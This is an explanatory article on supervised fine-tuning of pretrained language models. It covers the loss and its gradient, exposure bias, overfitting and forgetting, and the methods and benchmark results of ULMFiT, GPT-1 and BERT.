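# Supervised fine-tuning of pretrained language models: from ULMFiT and T5 to its limits on harder data

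## What supervised fine-tuning is and what its loss rewards

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained language model further on examples that pair an input with the output the model should give. An example might pair a film review with the label "positive", or a mathematics problem with a page of worked steps. Researchers established the method in 2018 and 2019 on tasks such as classifying texts and answering questions about a passage. Developers of reasoning models still typically begin with SFT after pretraining (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026, *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*). SFT works very well on some data and poorly on other data, and researchers still disagree about why. Much of the disagreement traces back to the formula for the loss, the number that training is designed to reduce.

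### From next-token probabilities to fine-tuning

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the model has a fixed list of many thousands of them. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example of a model that, given the text "So long and thanks for", assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To produce text, a program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text.

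Inside the network the probabilities start out as raw scores, one score z_k for each token k. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The exponential makes every value positive and the division makes them add up to 1, so raising one token's score lowers the probability of all the others.

Pretraining is the first and by far the longest stage of training. The model learns to predict each next token in an enormous body of text. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the right answers. To predict the word after "The square root of 4 is", the model has to learn a little arithmetic, and from other sentences it learns facts about flowers or novelists. The pretrained model continues whatever text it is given, so it may well follow a question with another question, since many web pages list questions one after another.

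Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts from the pretrained network and continues training it on new data, the labelled pairs. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) points out that SFT uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining.

### The cross-entropy loss

The simplest case is a class label. The model reads an input x, gives a probability to each possible class, and pays

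L = −log p(y | x)

where y is the correct class and log is the natural logarithm. A probability of 1 costs nothing. The cost grows without limit as the probability of the correct class approaches 0.

When the output is a sequence of tokens y_1, y_2 and so on, the loss adds up the same quantity over positions:

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1})

A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so L is also the negative log of the probability that the model would write the entire answer exactly as it appears in the data. Many implementations divide L by the number of tokens to get an average.

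When the target is a sequence, developers usually compute the loss only on the answer tokens. The model still reads the prompt, but its predictions of the prompt's tokens add nothing to the loss. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) expresses this as a weight on each token, 1 for the answer and 0 for the input. The documentation for Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, an open-source training tool, gives the same rule as the default for prompt-and-answer data.

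That may not be the best choice. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models on three datasets with 35 combinations of prompt weight and answer weight, for 525 runs in all. The usual setting was never the best, and the best setting beat it by an average of about 6.55% in relative terms. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the usual setting would rarely win even if all 35 were equally good, and the comparison picks the best setting using the same benchmark scores that measure the gain.

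### The gradient, and a worked example

Training lowers the loss in small steps. Each step computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change with each of the model's parameters, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step, and the batch size is the number of examples used to compute each gradient.

For the scores that go into the softmax, the gradient has a very simple form. Write c for the correct token and put the softmax formula into the loss for one position:

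ℓ = −log p_c = −z_c + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Now differentiate with respect to one score z_k. The first term contributes −1 if k is the correct token and nothing otherwise. The second term contributes exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is just p_k again. So

∂ℓ/∂z_k = p_k − 1 for the correct token
∂ℓ/∂z_k = p_k for every other token

which is also the form that *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) gives. Because training moves against the gradient, the correct token's score goes up with strength 1 − p_c, and every other token's score goes down with a strength equal to its own probability. The two sides balance exactly. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes the whole thing as an arrow that starts at the model's prediction and points to the "one-hot" target, a distribution with all its weight on the correct token.

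Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is" and, for simplicity, every city is a single token. If the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.7, Sydney 0.2 and all other tokens 0.1 in total, the loss is −log 0.7 = 0.357. Gradient descent pushes Canberra's score up with a strength of 0.3, Sydney's down with a strength of 0.2, and the other tokens' scores down with a combined strength of 0.1. If a worse model gives Canberra 0.01 and Sydney 0.9, the loss is 4.605, almost thirteen times as much. The upward push on Canberra's score is then 0.99, and the downward push on Sydney's is 0.9.

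Training effort therefore goes to the tokens that the model finds least likely, while a token already at 0.99 hardly moves anything. (One can also read this gradient as a kind of reward, the starting point of a method called Dynamic Fine-Tuning.)

The formula has no term for truth. If the training data named Sydney as Australia's capital, training would raise Sydney's score, and the push would be strongest in a model that had correctly given Sydney a low probability. The formula also gives no credit for a good paraphrase. "It's Canberra" and "The answer is Canberra" are equally correct, but only the version in the data counts as right. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) call this a significant limitation on small datasets, where the loss favours the few answers in the data over other plausible ones. Their tests across several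 model families confirm that the range of a model's outputs narrows after SFT. Every token has equal weight in the loss, so in a long solution the digit that decides the result counts as much as the "therefore" before it.

The loss does not measure whether a training example is correct, but in some settings this does less harm than one might expect. Kopiczko and colleagues took long mathematical solutions written by a stronger model and separated those that reached the right answer from those that did not. They then trained Olmo3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on each set separately. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition with 30 problems a year, the model trained on failed solutions scored 40.0% and the model trained on correct ones scored 37.3%. The gap is less than one problem, so the safe conclusion is that training on failed solutions was no worse. One explanation they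 offer is that the failed solutions came from harder problems and still showed useful ways of approaching them.

### Teacher forcing and the mismatch it leaves

In the sequence formula, each probability depends on y_1 … y_{t−1}, the correct earlier tokens copied from the data. Even if the model would have written a wrong third word, during training it predicts the fourth word from the correct first three. Researchers call this teacher forcing. Because the correct history is available in advance, the computer can score all positions of an answer at once.

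During training, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens. In use, it continues from its own tokens, right or wrong, so one bad token can lead to text unlike anything it saw in training. This mismatch is usually called exposure bias. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, warned that an early mistake is fed back as input and can quickly grow. During training, they randomly replaced some of the correct tokens with the model's own, and did so more often as training went on. On image captioning, this raised a score for overlap with human captions from 28.8 to 30.6. Using the model's own tokens all the time cut the score to 11.2, because an untrained model's tokens are mostly noise.

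Researchers have disagreed about how much harm the mismatch does. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) gave a model trained on Wikipedia either a real opening or one it had written itself, and compared the continuations. Real openings changed standard scores for quality and diversity by less than one percent, though they should have helped a lot if the mismatch were serious. Longer openings did not noticeably widen the gap, and the model wrote passable sentences even after openings with shuffled words.

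*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) reached the opposite conclusion. It used a result from imitation learning, the study of machines that copy an expert. If a model's average error per step is ε when it continues from correct text, its total error over T steps of its own text should lie between Tε, if mistakes don't cause further mistakes, and T²ε in the worst case. The paper tested a small version of GPT-2 against a fine-tuned GPT-2 that stood in for the expert. Total error grew faster than text length, but it exceeded the lower bound by only 61% when the model always took the most probable token and 39% when it sampled freely. With texts of up to 512 tokens, the worst case would have been hundreds of times the lower bound, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

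Errors do more damage in calculation than in prose. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running sum over many turns, with all the numbers supplied, and altered the record so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The larger that share, the worse the models did at turn 100, and this was true of larger models too. So errors not only compound over the steps of a task but also make further errors more likely. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer did not show the effect. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) attributes the problem to a lack of practice at producing the words that bring a solution back on course after it has gone wrong.

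### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model on its own attempts. The model samples complete answers to a prompt, called rollouts. A program or another model gives each rollout a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and the update makes the rewarded rollouts more likely. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) writes the goal as the expected reward minus a penalty for the KL divergence between the current model and the initial one, a measure of how much their probability distributions differ. Text is on-policy if the model being trained wrote it at its current stage. Solutions by people or other models are off-policy, and the model's own earlier answers become off-policy as it changes. With rewards of 0 and 1, RL closely resembles SFT. *RL's Razor* (2025) notes that the simplest such method amounts to sampling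 from the model and doing SFT on the correct answers only. But RL rewards a correct answer in any wording, so the model need not match a reference text. However, a model that never samples a correct rollout has no correct answer to learn from, whereas SFT could train it on a supplied solution.

### Overfitting, forgetting and unfamiliar tests

Overfitting means a model keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new examples of the same kind. The classic sign is a U-shaped curve, in which the loss on held-out examples falls and then rises. *FictionalQA* (2025) reports this curve for models trained repeatedly on invented documents until they could reproduce them word for word.

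A rising loss does not always mean worse answers, however, because the loss measures agreement with the reference wording. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that after 20 epochs, or passes through the data, a model's fit to the reference answers had deteriorated badly, but its test accuracy stayed above 70%. Kopiczko and colleagues found a larger effect with Olmo3-7B, which averaged 39% on three difficult reasoning tests after 32 epochs on 1,600 examples, against 17% after one epoch on 51,200 examples, with the same number of updates. Part of the reason is that the single-epoch models finished only 24% of their answers before the length limit, while the 32-epoch models finished about 89%.

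Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier knowledge or skills as a model trains on something new. Chen and colleagues measured it as the average drop in accuracy on tasks outside the training set, and found that SFT caused more forgetting than RL in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. *RL's Razor* links the amount of forgetting to the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original on the new task. A more recent paper, *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026), attributes much of the forgetting to the training settings. It repeated an experiment on tool use with a lower learning rate and smaller batches. The model scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task, about one question in a test of 97, but kept 9.27 points more of its earlier abilities. A report of forgetting is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the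 learning rate was chosen.

A test is out-of-distribution (OOD) when its items differ systematically from the training examples, for instance in rules, subject or difficulty. An ordinary test set is a random sample of the same data as the training examples, so a model can do well on it by learning patterns specific to that dataset. If a model is fine-tuned on sums of three-digit numbers, other three-digit sums are in-distribution and six-digit sums are OOD. The term is relative to the fine-tuning data, so the model may already have seen OOD material during pretraining, which outsiders can rarely check.

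### Four meanings of "harder data"

"Harder" is a looser word, and work on fine-tuning uses it for at least four things that need not go together.

- **Items that defeat shortcuts.** If sentences with "not" nearly always carry the same label in the training data, a model can score well by spotting the word. Test items that break the pattern will expose it, though a person may find them no more difficult than the old ones.
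- **Problems that need more steps.** Each step of a long word problem may be easy, and the difficulty lies in getting all of them right in order.
- **Facts the model does not know.** The birthplace of a minor painter takes one step to state. If pretraining never covered it, fine-tuning has to put in something new, where otherwise it would bring out something already there.
- **Items harder than those in training.** A model may learn from third-grade science questions and then face college ones. Here the result depends on the yardstick, since school grade, length of solution and the share of people who answer correctly can rank the same questions differently.

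## ULMFiT (2018): fine-tuning a language model to classify text

ULMFiT (Universal Language Model Fine-tuning) is a method for turning a pretrained language model into a text classifier, such as one that marks film reviews as positive or negative. Howard and Ruder (2018) introduced it in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* to bring the fine-tuning of pretrained models, already standard in computer vision, to language. The setting is about as easy as supervised fine-tuning gets, because the output is a single label and the test texts come from the same collections as the training texts.

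### Transfer before ULMFiT

By 2018 vision researchers rarely trained a network from scratch. They took one that had already learned to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and fine-tuned it for their task. Language researchers mostly transferred a single layer, the word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned from a large body of text. Everything above that layer started from random weights, so the network had to use the task's own labelled examples to learn how words combine.

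Two methods had gone further. McCann, Bradbury and colleagues (2017) introduced CoVe (context vectors) in *Learned in Translation*. They trained a network to translate English into German on up to 7 million sentence pairs and kept the part that processes the English. They then ran each sentence of a new task through it and attached the outputs to the ordinary word vectors, so that "bank" got different numbers beside "river" than beside "loan". Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) introduced ELMo in *Deep contextualized word representations*. They replaced translation with language modelling in both directions on about 30 million sentences, and each task's network learned its own weighted average of the language model's layers. ELMo raised the best known results on six tasks, including question answering. Both methods are feature-based, meaning that the pretrained network stays fixed while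 a second, often elaborate, network learns the task from its outputs.

Some evidence suggested that fine-tuning the whole network would not work for language. In *How Transferable are Neural Networks in NLP Applications?*, Mou, Meng and colleagues (2016) trained a network to judge sentiment on 550,000 film reviews and then fine-tuned it on smaller datasets. On a second sentiment dataset, accuracy rose from 75.1% to 81.4%. On sorting questions by the kind of answer they call for (a place, a number), it fell from 90.8% to 90.4%, and transferring only the word vectors did better, at about 93%. They concluded that transfer depends on how close the two tasks are in meaning. But their first task was a narrow labelled one, and predicting the next word of any text takes much more of the knowledge needed to sort questions than judging sentiment does.

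Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, had already tried training a network on language modelling before classification. On IMDb, a set of film reviews with 25,000 labelled training examples and 50,000 unlabelled ones, a network with random starting weights had an error rate of 13.5%. Training it first on language modelling with these reviews cut this to 7.64%, and training it first to reproduce each review from memory cut it to 7.24%. On Rotten Tomatoes, a set of about 10,700 single sentences, language modelling on the dataset's own text raised the error rate from 20.3% to 21.7%, while the reproduction task on 7.9 million Amazon film reviews lowered it to 16.7%. Howard and Ruder described the method as needing millions of documents from the same domain. That fits the Rotten Tomatoes results but overstates the requirement for IMDb, where 75,000 reviews were enough to nearly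 halve the error rate.

"Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification" argued that fine-tuning language models was a sound idea held back by poor training technique. The models overfitted small datasets and lost what they had learned in pretraining once a classifier was attached.

### The three stages

ULMFiT starts from an LSTM, a network that reads a text one token at a time and carries a running summary, the hidden state, from each token to the next. The version it uses, AWD-LSTM, has three layers and relies heavily on dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to limit overfitting.

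In the first stage, the LSTM learns to predict the next word on WikiText-103, a set of 28,595 Wikipedia articles with 103 million words. This stage takes the most compute, but it only has to be run once for all later tasks.

The second stage continues training the model to predict the next word, now on text from the target task. For IMDb, this text is film reviews, whose vocabulary and tone differ from an encyclopedia's. This stage doesn't use the labels, so unlabelled reviews are as useful as labelled ones.

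Only the third stage is supervised. Howard and Ruder put two new layers on top of the language model, the last of which gives a probability for each class, and trained the result on the labelled examples. Since the few words that settle a review's verdict can stand anywhere in it, the classifier receives more than the final hidden state h_T. It also gets the maximum and the mean of each hidden value over the document, or over as much of it as fits in memory:

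h_c = [h_T, maxpool(H), meanpool(H)]

where H is the set of hidden states. They then built a second classifier from a language model that reads text backwards, and averaged the two predictions.

### Learning rates and gradual unfreezing

In the last two stages, the model has to learn the new task without losing what it has already learned. Howard and Ruder used three techniques for this, two in both stages and the third only for the classifier.

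The first, which they named discriminative fine-tuning, gives each layer its own learning rate. Earlier work on images had found that low layers hold general features and high layers more specialised ones, so the low layers should change less. With θ^l for the parameters of layer l, η^l for its learning rate and J for the loss, each step is

θ^l ← θ^l − η^l · ∇J(θ^l)

and each layer's rate is the rate of the layer above divided by 2.6:

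η^(l−1) = η^l / 2.6

A learning rate of 0.01 at the top layer becomes 0.0038 one layer down, 0.0015 two layers down and 0.0006 three layers down. Howard and Ruder found the divisor of 2.6 by trial.

The second device changes the rate over time. It rises quickly in a straight line and then falls slowly in another, a shape they called slanted triangular. Let T be the total number of steps, f the fraction of them spent rising, η_max the peak rate and r the ratio of the peak to the lowest rate. The rise ends at step c = f·T, rounded down. At step t,

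p = t / c, if t < c
p = 1 − (t − c) / (c · (1/f − 1)), otherwise
η_t = η_max · (1 + p · (r − 1)) / r

so p climbs from 0 to 1 and returns to 0. Howard and Ruder generally used f = 0.1, r = 32 and a peak of 0.01. In a run of 1,000 steps, c is then 100. The rate starts at 0.01/32, or 0.00031, and peaks at 0.01 at step 100. At step 550, halfway down the slope, p = 1 − 450/900 = 0.5, and the rate is 0.01 × 16.5/32, about 0.0052. It ends where it began. The short rise is meant to bring the model quickly to a suitable region of parameter values, and the long decline to refine it there.

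The third technique, gradual unfreezing, is used when training the classifier. The new layers start with random weights, so their first errors are large, and training every layer at once would let those errors disrupt the pretrained layers. Howard and Ruder therefore froze the pretrained layers at first and trained only the top for one epoch. They then unfroze the next layer down, trained for another epoch, and repeated this until they were training the whole network.

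### Results on six datasets

Howard and Ruder used the same network and nearly the same settings on six public datasets. The error rates below are the percentages of test examples misclassified, and the earlier results are the best ones Howard and Ruder cite.

| Dataset | What the model sorts | Classes | Training examples | Best earlier error | ULMFiT error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | film reviews, by sentiment | 2 | 25,000 | 5.9 | 4.6 |
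| TREC-6 | questions, by type | 6 | 5,500 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| AG | news, by topic | 4 | 120,000 | 6.57 | 5.01 |
| DBpedia | encyclopedia entries, by topic | 14 | 560,000 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Yelp-bi | customer reviews, by sentiment | 2 | 560,000 | 2.64 | 2.16 |
| Yelp-full | customer reviews, by star rating | 5 | 650,000 | 30.58 | 29.98 |

ULMFiT came first on all six datasets, but its lead varied widely. On IMDb, which has 25,000 test reviews, it made about 325 fewer mistakes. On TREC-6, which has only 500 test questions, the difference was one or two questions, which Howard and Ruder say is not statistically significant. They report in the abstract that ULMFiT cuts the error by 18–24% on the majority of datasets, but the reduction is in that range on three of the six.

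The 4.6% error rate on IMDb comes from averaging the pair of models; the forward model alone had an error rate of 5.30%. Shleifer (2019) reran the published code in *Low Resource Text Classification with ULMFit and Backtranslation* and got nearly the same result for the forward model, 5.32%, but a higher error rate for the pair, 5.14%. This is still lower than 5.9%, but by a smaller margin.

ULMFiT drew most notice for how little labelled data it needed. With 100 labelled examples, it matched a network trained from scratch on 10 times as many for IMDb and 20 times as many for AG. When the second stage also used unlabelled text (50,000 reviews for IMDb, 100,000 articles for AG), these multiples rose to 100 for IMDb and 50 for AG. On TREC-6, the extra text made little difference.

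These factors need some care because Howard and Ruder tuned their settings on a labelled IMDb validation set many times larger than 100 reviews, which someone with only 100 labels would not have. A deep network trained from scratch on a few hundred examples is also a weak baseline. Usherwood and Smit (2019), in *Low-Shot Classification*, compared ULMFiT with older, simpler methods on Amazon reviews in three classes. With 100 labels per class, ULMFiT got 45.0% right and naive Bayes, which just adds up the evidence of separate words and phrases, got 49.1%. With 1,000 per class, the scores were 56.6% and 61.3%. They deliberately gave ULMFiT no unlabelled text beyond the labelled examples, which is the worst case for it because its second stage benefits greatly from such text. So ULMFiT can work well with 100 labels, provided there is plenty of unlabelled text of the same kind.

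### What each part contributed

Howard and Ruder removed or replaced parts of ULMFiT one at a time to find out which mattered. They held out a tenth of the training data and measured the error on it, using only the forward model.

| How the classifier was trained | IMDb | TREC-6 | AG |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 9.93 | 13.36 | 6.81 |
| Only the last layer | 6.49 | 16.09 | 8.38 |
| All layers at one rate | 6.87 | 6.86 | 5.81 |
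| All layers, layer-wise rates | 5.57 | 6.21 | 5.62 |
| Gradual unfreezing alone | 6.37 | 6.86 | 5.81 |
| Unfreezing and layer-wise rates | 5.39 | 5.86 | 6.04 |
| Unfreezing and slanted schedule | 5.04 | 6.02 | 5.35 |
| All three devices | 5.00 | 5.69 | 5.38 |

Fine-tuning every layer in the plain way lowers the error on IMDb from 9.93% to 6.87%, and the full method lowers it to 5.00%. Most of the second drop seems to come from the learning-rate schedule, since gradual unfreezing with that schedule reaches 5.04%. The remaining difference of 0.04 percentage points is one review out of the 2,500 held out.

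The evidence for gradual unfreezing is weak. On its own, it helped on IMDb and made no difference on the other two datasets. The table has no row with layer-wise rates and the schedule but without unfreezing, so we can't tell from it what unfreezing adds to the full method. The comparison for layer-wise rates also raised the learning rate in the upper layers. The plain version used 0.001 throughout, while the layer-wise version started at 0.01 in the top layer and was still at 0.0015 two layers down. Some of the gain may therefore come from faster learning in the upper layers, and slower learning in the lower ones may contribute little.

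A separate test skipped pretraining on Wikipedia. The error on TREC-6 rose from 5.69% to 10.67%. On IMDb it rose only from 5.00% to 5.63%, far below the 9.93% of a classifier trained from scratch, presumably because the model still learned from the reviews in stage two. Keeping Wikipedia but skipping stage two raised the IMDb error to 6.99%. The language model therefore learned more of use from IMDb's tens of thousands of reviews than from Wikipedia, much as Dai and Le's results would suggest, but it needed Wikipedia when it had only TREC-6's 5,500 short questions. The TREC-6 result also qualifies Mou and colleagues' finding, since knowledge from an unrelated task did carry over to classifying questions.

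Howard and Ruder also tracked the error during training. With plain fine-tuning on IMDb, the error was lowest after the first epoch and then rose, while with ULMFiT it stayed level or fell until late in training. They attributed the rise to both overfitting and catastrophic forgetting. The curves can't separate these two causes because they show only the error on the new task.

### Limits, and the problem of sentence pairs

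All six datasets are for classifying English text, although the method is called "universal". Howard and Ruder expected it to extend easily to labelling each word in a sentence, but thought that question answering and entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) might need new ways of pretraining and fine-tuning.

That caution proved right for LSTMs. In *To Tune or Not to Tune?*, Peters, Ruder and Smith (2019) fine-tuned ELMo's language model with layer-wise rates and the slanted schedule, and compared it with the usual frozen version. The two were close at classifying the sentiment of single sentences, with 91.2% for fine-tuning and 91.8% for frozen features. On a large dataset of sentence pairs labeled for entailment, fine-tuning scored 76.4% and frozen features 79.6%. BERT, the pretrained model that Google released late in 2018, scored 84.6% on the entailment dataset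 either way. Peters and his co-authors suggest a likely reason. BERT is a transformer, a network that relates every token to every other token in each layer, whereas an LSTM has to carry the first sentence in its hidden state while it reads the second. If they are right, much of the difficulty came from the type of network.

### Which techniques lasted

Transformers soon replaced the LSTM, but stage two worked well with them too. Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2019), in *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?*, found that the smaller of the two BERT models had an error rate of 5.40% on IMDb after ordinary fine-tuning, worse than ULMFiT's 4.6%. Continuing its pretraining on the IMDb training text before fine-tuning lowered the error to 4.37%. With only 100 labelled reviews (0.4% of the training set), the same step cut the error from 17.26% to 9.23%. Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020),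 in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, tested the idea on eight classification tasks in four domains, including biomedical papers and news. Further pretraining on text from the domain improved results, and pretraining on the task's own unlabelled text improved them again.

Later work also kept the general shape of the slanted learning-rate schedule. Sun and colleagues used it to fine-tune BERT, with the rate rising over the first tenth of the steps. Many recipes since then keep the short rise but replace the straight decline with a curved one.

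Layer-wise learning rates are still common, but they now differ much less from one layer to the next. Dividing the rate by 2.6 at every layer suits a network with three or four layers, but in the smaller BERT, which has 12, it would leave the bottom layer learning some 37,000 times more slowly than the top one. Sun and colleagues multiplied the rate by 0.95 per layer, and the IMDb error went from 5.42% to 5.40%, a difference of five reviews in 25,000. A factor of 0.85 raised it to 5.65%. According to Vysyaraju, Duvvuri and colleagues (2026), in *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks*, layer-wise rates are now routine in fine-tuning transformers for both text and images. They help where the lower layers hold features worth keeping, and hinder training where those layers still need to change a lot. The right factor also varies with the data. *Pretraining and Distillation Matter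 More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026) reports 91.03% accuracy on microscope images of cells with one rate for all layers, 90.51% with a factor of 0.70 borrowed from work on ordinary photographs, and 91.1% with 0.85.

Gradual unfreezing has the most mixed record. The T5 paper, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), found it slightly worse than plain fine-tuning on every task, though somewhat faster. *Exploring Efficient Learning of Small BERT Networks with LoRA and DoRA* (2025) reports better convergence when unfreezing three of BERT's layers per epoch. *Adaptive transfer learning for surgical tool presence detection in laparoscopic videos* (2025) compared methods on video of keyhole surgery, which looks very little like the photographs used in pretraining. Unfreezing from the top down gave the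 second-worst result, while unfreezing from the bottom up came close to ordinary fine-tuning. This would make sense if the lowest layers most need to change. The full procedure is still used in large models. *MOSS-Speech* (2025) describes a system that answers speech with speech, whose 32 transformer layers are unfrozen one after another from the top, 5,000 steps apart. A simpler version, used in *UltraBench 2* (2026) for ultrasound images, trains only the new output layer for a while and then everything together.

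Small fine-tuned classifiers remain in use alongside large models that need only a prompt. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared BERT and similar models with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on IMDb and three other standard datasets. The fine-tuned models were competitive and often better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost. Prompted models can be more accurate when the categories are finer and the models are newer. In *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (2026), Gemini-3.5-Flash, given a few examples in its prompt, beat every fine-tuned BERT-style model at naming the emotion in a review, but all the prompted models were ten to a thousand times slower than the fine-tuned ones.

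## BERT (2018): one pretrained model for many tasks, and the shortcuts it learned

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a pretrained language model that Google released in October 2018. Its developers used one short recipe to fine-tune it for eleven tasks, from judging sentiment to finding an answer in a passage, and set a new record on each. It performed well on sentence pairs, the weak point of fine-tuned LSTMs such as ULMFiT's. But within months, other researchers found that a fine-tuned BERT often classified sentence pairs by their shared words rather than their meaning.

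### GPT-1: one network, rewritten inputs

Before BERT, in June 2018, OpenAI fine-tuned a single transformer for many tasks. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues pretrained a 12-layer network, later called GPT-1, to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books. They kept the same network for every task and rewrote the inputs, whereas ELMo's users added a different network for each kind of task. For entailment, they joined the two sentences with a delimiter token. To judge whether two sentences mean the same, they ran the pair in both orders and added the results, because the sentences have no natural order. For multiple choice, they ran the passage and question once with each possible answer and used a softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. The only new parameters were one output layer and the vectors for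 the delimiters.

The loss had two parts:

L = L_task + 0.5 · L_LM

L_task is the cross-entropy on the correct label, and L_LM is the cross-entropy of predicting the input text itself, as in pretraining. Radford and colleagues added the second term because it seemed to improve generalisation and speed up training, but their comparison only weakly supports it. Over eight tasks, the average score was 74.7 with the extra term and 75.0 without it. The term helped on the three largest datasets and the smallest one, and hurt on the four in between. Pretraining mattered far more, since the same network trained only on the labelled data averaged 59.9. Replacing the transformer with an LSTM lowered the average to 69.1.

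GPT-1 beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 datasets. One exception was RTE, a small entailment dataset, where it scored 56.0% and an earlier LSTM trained on several tasks at once scored 61.7%.

### Masked words and the classification layer

GPT-1 reads from left to right, so what it computes for a token depends only on the tokens before it. Devlin, Chang and colleagues argued in *BERT* (2018) that this limits a model when the whole text is available from the start. A model trained to predict the next token can't also use the tokens that come later, because it would then see the token it has to predict. So Devlin and colleagues hid some tokens and trained BERT to predict them from the tokens on both sides.

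For each training text, a program picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the loss counts only these. If it picks "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", it replaces the word with a special mask token 80% of the time, replaces it with a random word such as "apple" 10% of the time, and leaves it unchanged 10% of the time. BERT uses this mixture because the mask token never appears during fine-tuning, so a model that had learned to handle only masked text might do worse. The mixture made little difference to fine-tuning. On MNLI, an entailment dataset, BERT scored 84.2% with the mixture and 84.3% when every picked token became a mask.

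A second pretraining task prepared BERT to work with pairs of sentences. The model read two stretches of text and predicted whether the second followed the first in the original text, which it did half the time. The training data was English Wikipedia and a collection of books, totaling 3.3 billion words. Devlin and colleagues trained two sizes, BERT-base with 110 million parameters and BERT-large with 340 million, and each took four days to pretrain.

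Every input to BERT begins with a special classification token that stands for no word. After the last layer, the vector C at this position serves as a summary of the input. To classify among K labels, one adds a matrix W with a row for each label and computes

p = softmax(C Wᵀ)

The loss is the usual cross-entropy, with no language-modelling term. For three labels, W has 3,072 parameters in BERT-large, so nearly everything the classifier uses comes from pretraining. Fine-tuning updates all the parameters, both pretrained and new.

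For finding an answer in a passage, the new parameters are two vectors, S for the start of the answer and E for its end. T_i is BERT's final vector at token i. A softmax over the scores S · T_i gives each token's probability of starting the answer, and a softmax over E · T_i does the same for the end. The model returns the span from token i to token j with the highest S · T_i + E · T_j, where j can't come before i.

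BERT's fine-tuning recipe was much simpler than ULMFiT's, with one learning rate for all layers and no gradual unfreezing. Devlin and colleagues recommended two to four epochs, batches of 16 or 32 examples, and a peak learning rate of 0.00005, 0.00003 or 0.00002, chosen by trying them all. Reproducing each result from the pretrained model took an hour or less on a single Cloud TPU, hardware that Google rents out for machine learning.

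### Results on GLUE and SQuAD

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a set of nine English tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled to reward models that work across many tasks. They deliberately included some tasks with few training examples, because a model needs general knowledge of language to do well on them. Devlin and colleagues left out one task because of faults in its data, so the scores below cover the other eight. Higher scores are better.

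| Task | What the model judges | Training examples | Best before GPT-1 | GPT-1 | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | whether one sentence follows from another | 392,000 | 80.6 | 82.1 | 84.6 | 86.7 |
| QQP | whether two questions ask the same thing | 363,000 | 66.1 | 70.3 | 71.2 | 72.1 |
| QNLI | whether a sentence answers a question | 108,000 | 82.3 | 87.4 | 90.5 | 92.7 |
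| SST-2 | sentiment of a film review sentence | 67,000 | 93.2 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 94.9 |
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | 8,500 | 35.0 | 45.4 | 52.1 | 60.5 |
| STS-B | how similar two sentences are | 5,700 | 81.0 | 80.0 | 85.8 | 86.5 |
| MRPC | whether two sentences are paraphrases | 3,500 | 86.0 | 82.3 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
| RTE | whether one sentence follows from another | 2,500 | 61.7 | 56.0 | 66.4 | 70.1 |

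Better pretraining helped most where labels were scarce. BERT-large beat GPT-1 by 1.8 to 5.3 points on the four largest datasets and by 6.5 to 15.1 points on the four smallest. A larger model also helped on small datasets, despite the risk of overfitting. On MRPC, which has about 3,500 examples, accuracy rose from 79.8% with a 3-layer BERT to 87.8% with the 24-layer one.

SQuAD is a set of 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. Its usual metric, F1, measures how much the words in the predicted answer overlap with those in the reference answer. An ensemble of seven BERT-large models, trained with some extra data, scored 93.2, compared with 91.7 for the best earlier system and 91.2 for people. A second version of the test includes questions that have no answer in the passage. BERT-large scored 83.1 on this version, five points above the previous best but below the human score of 89.5.

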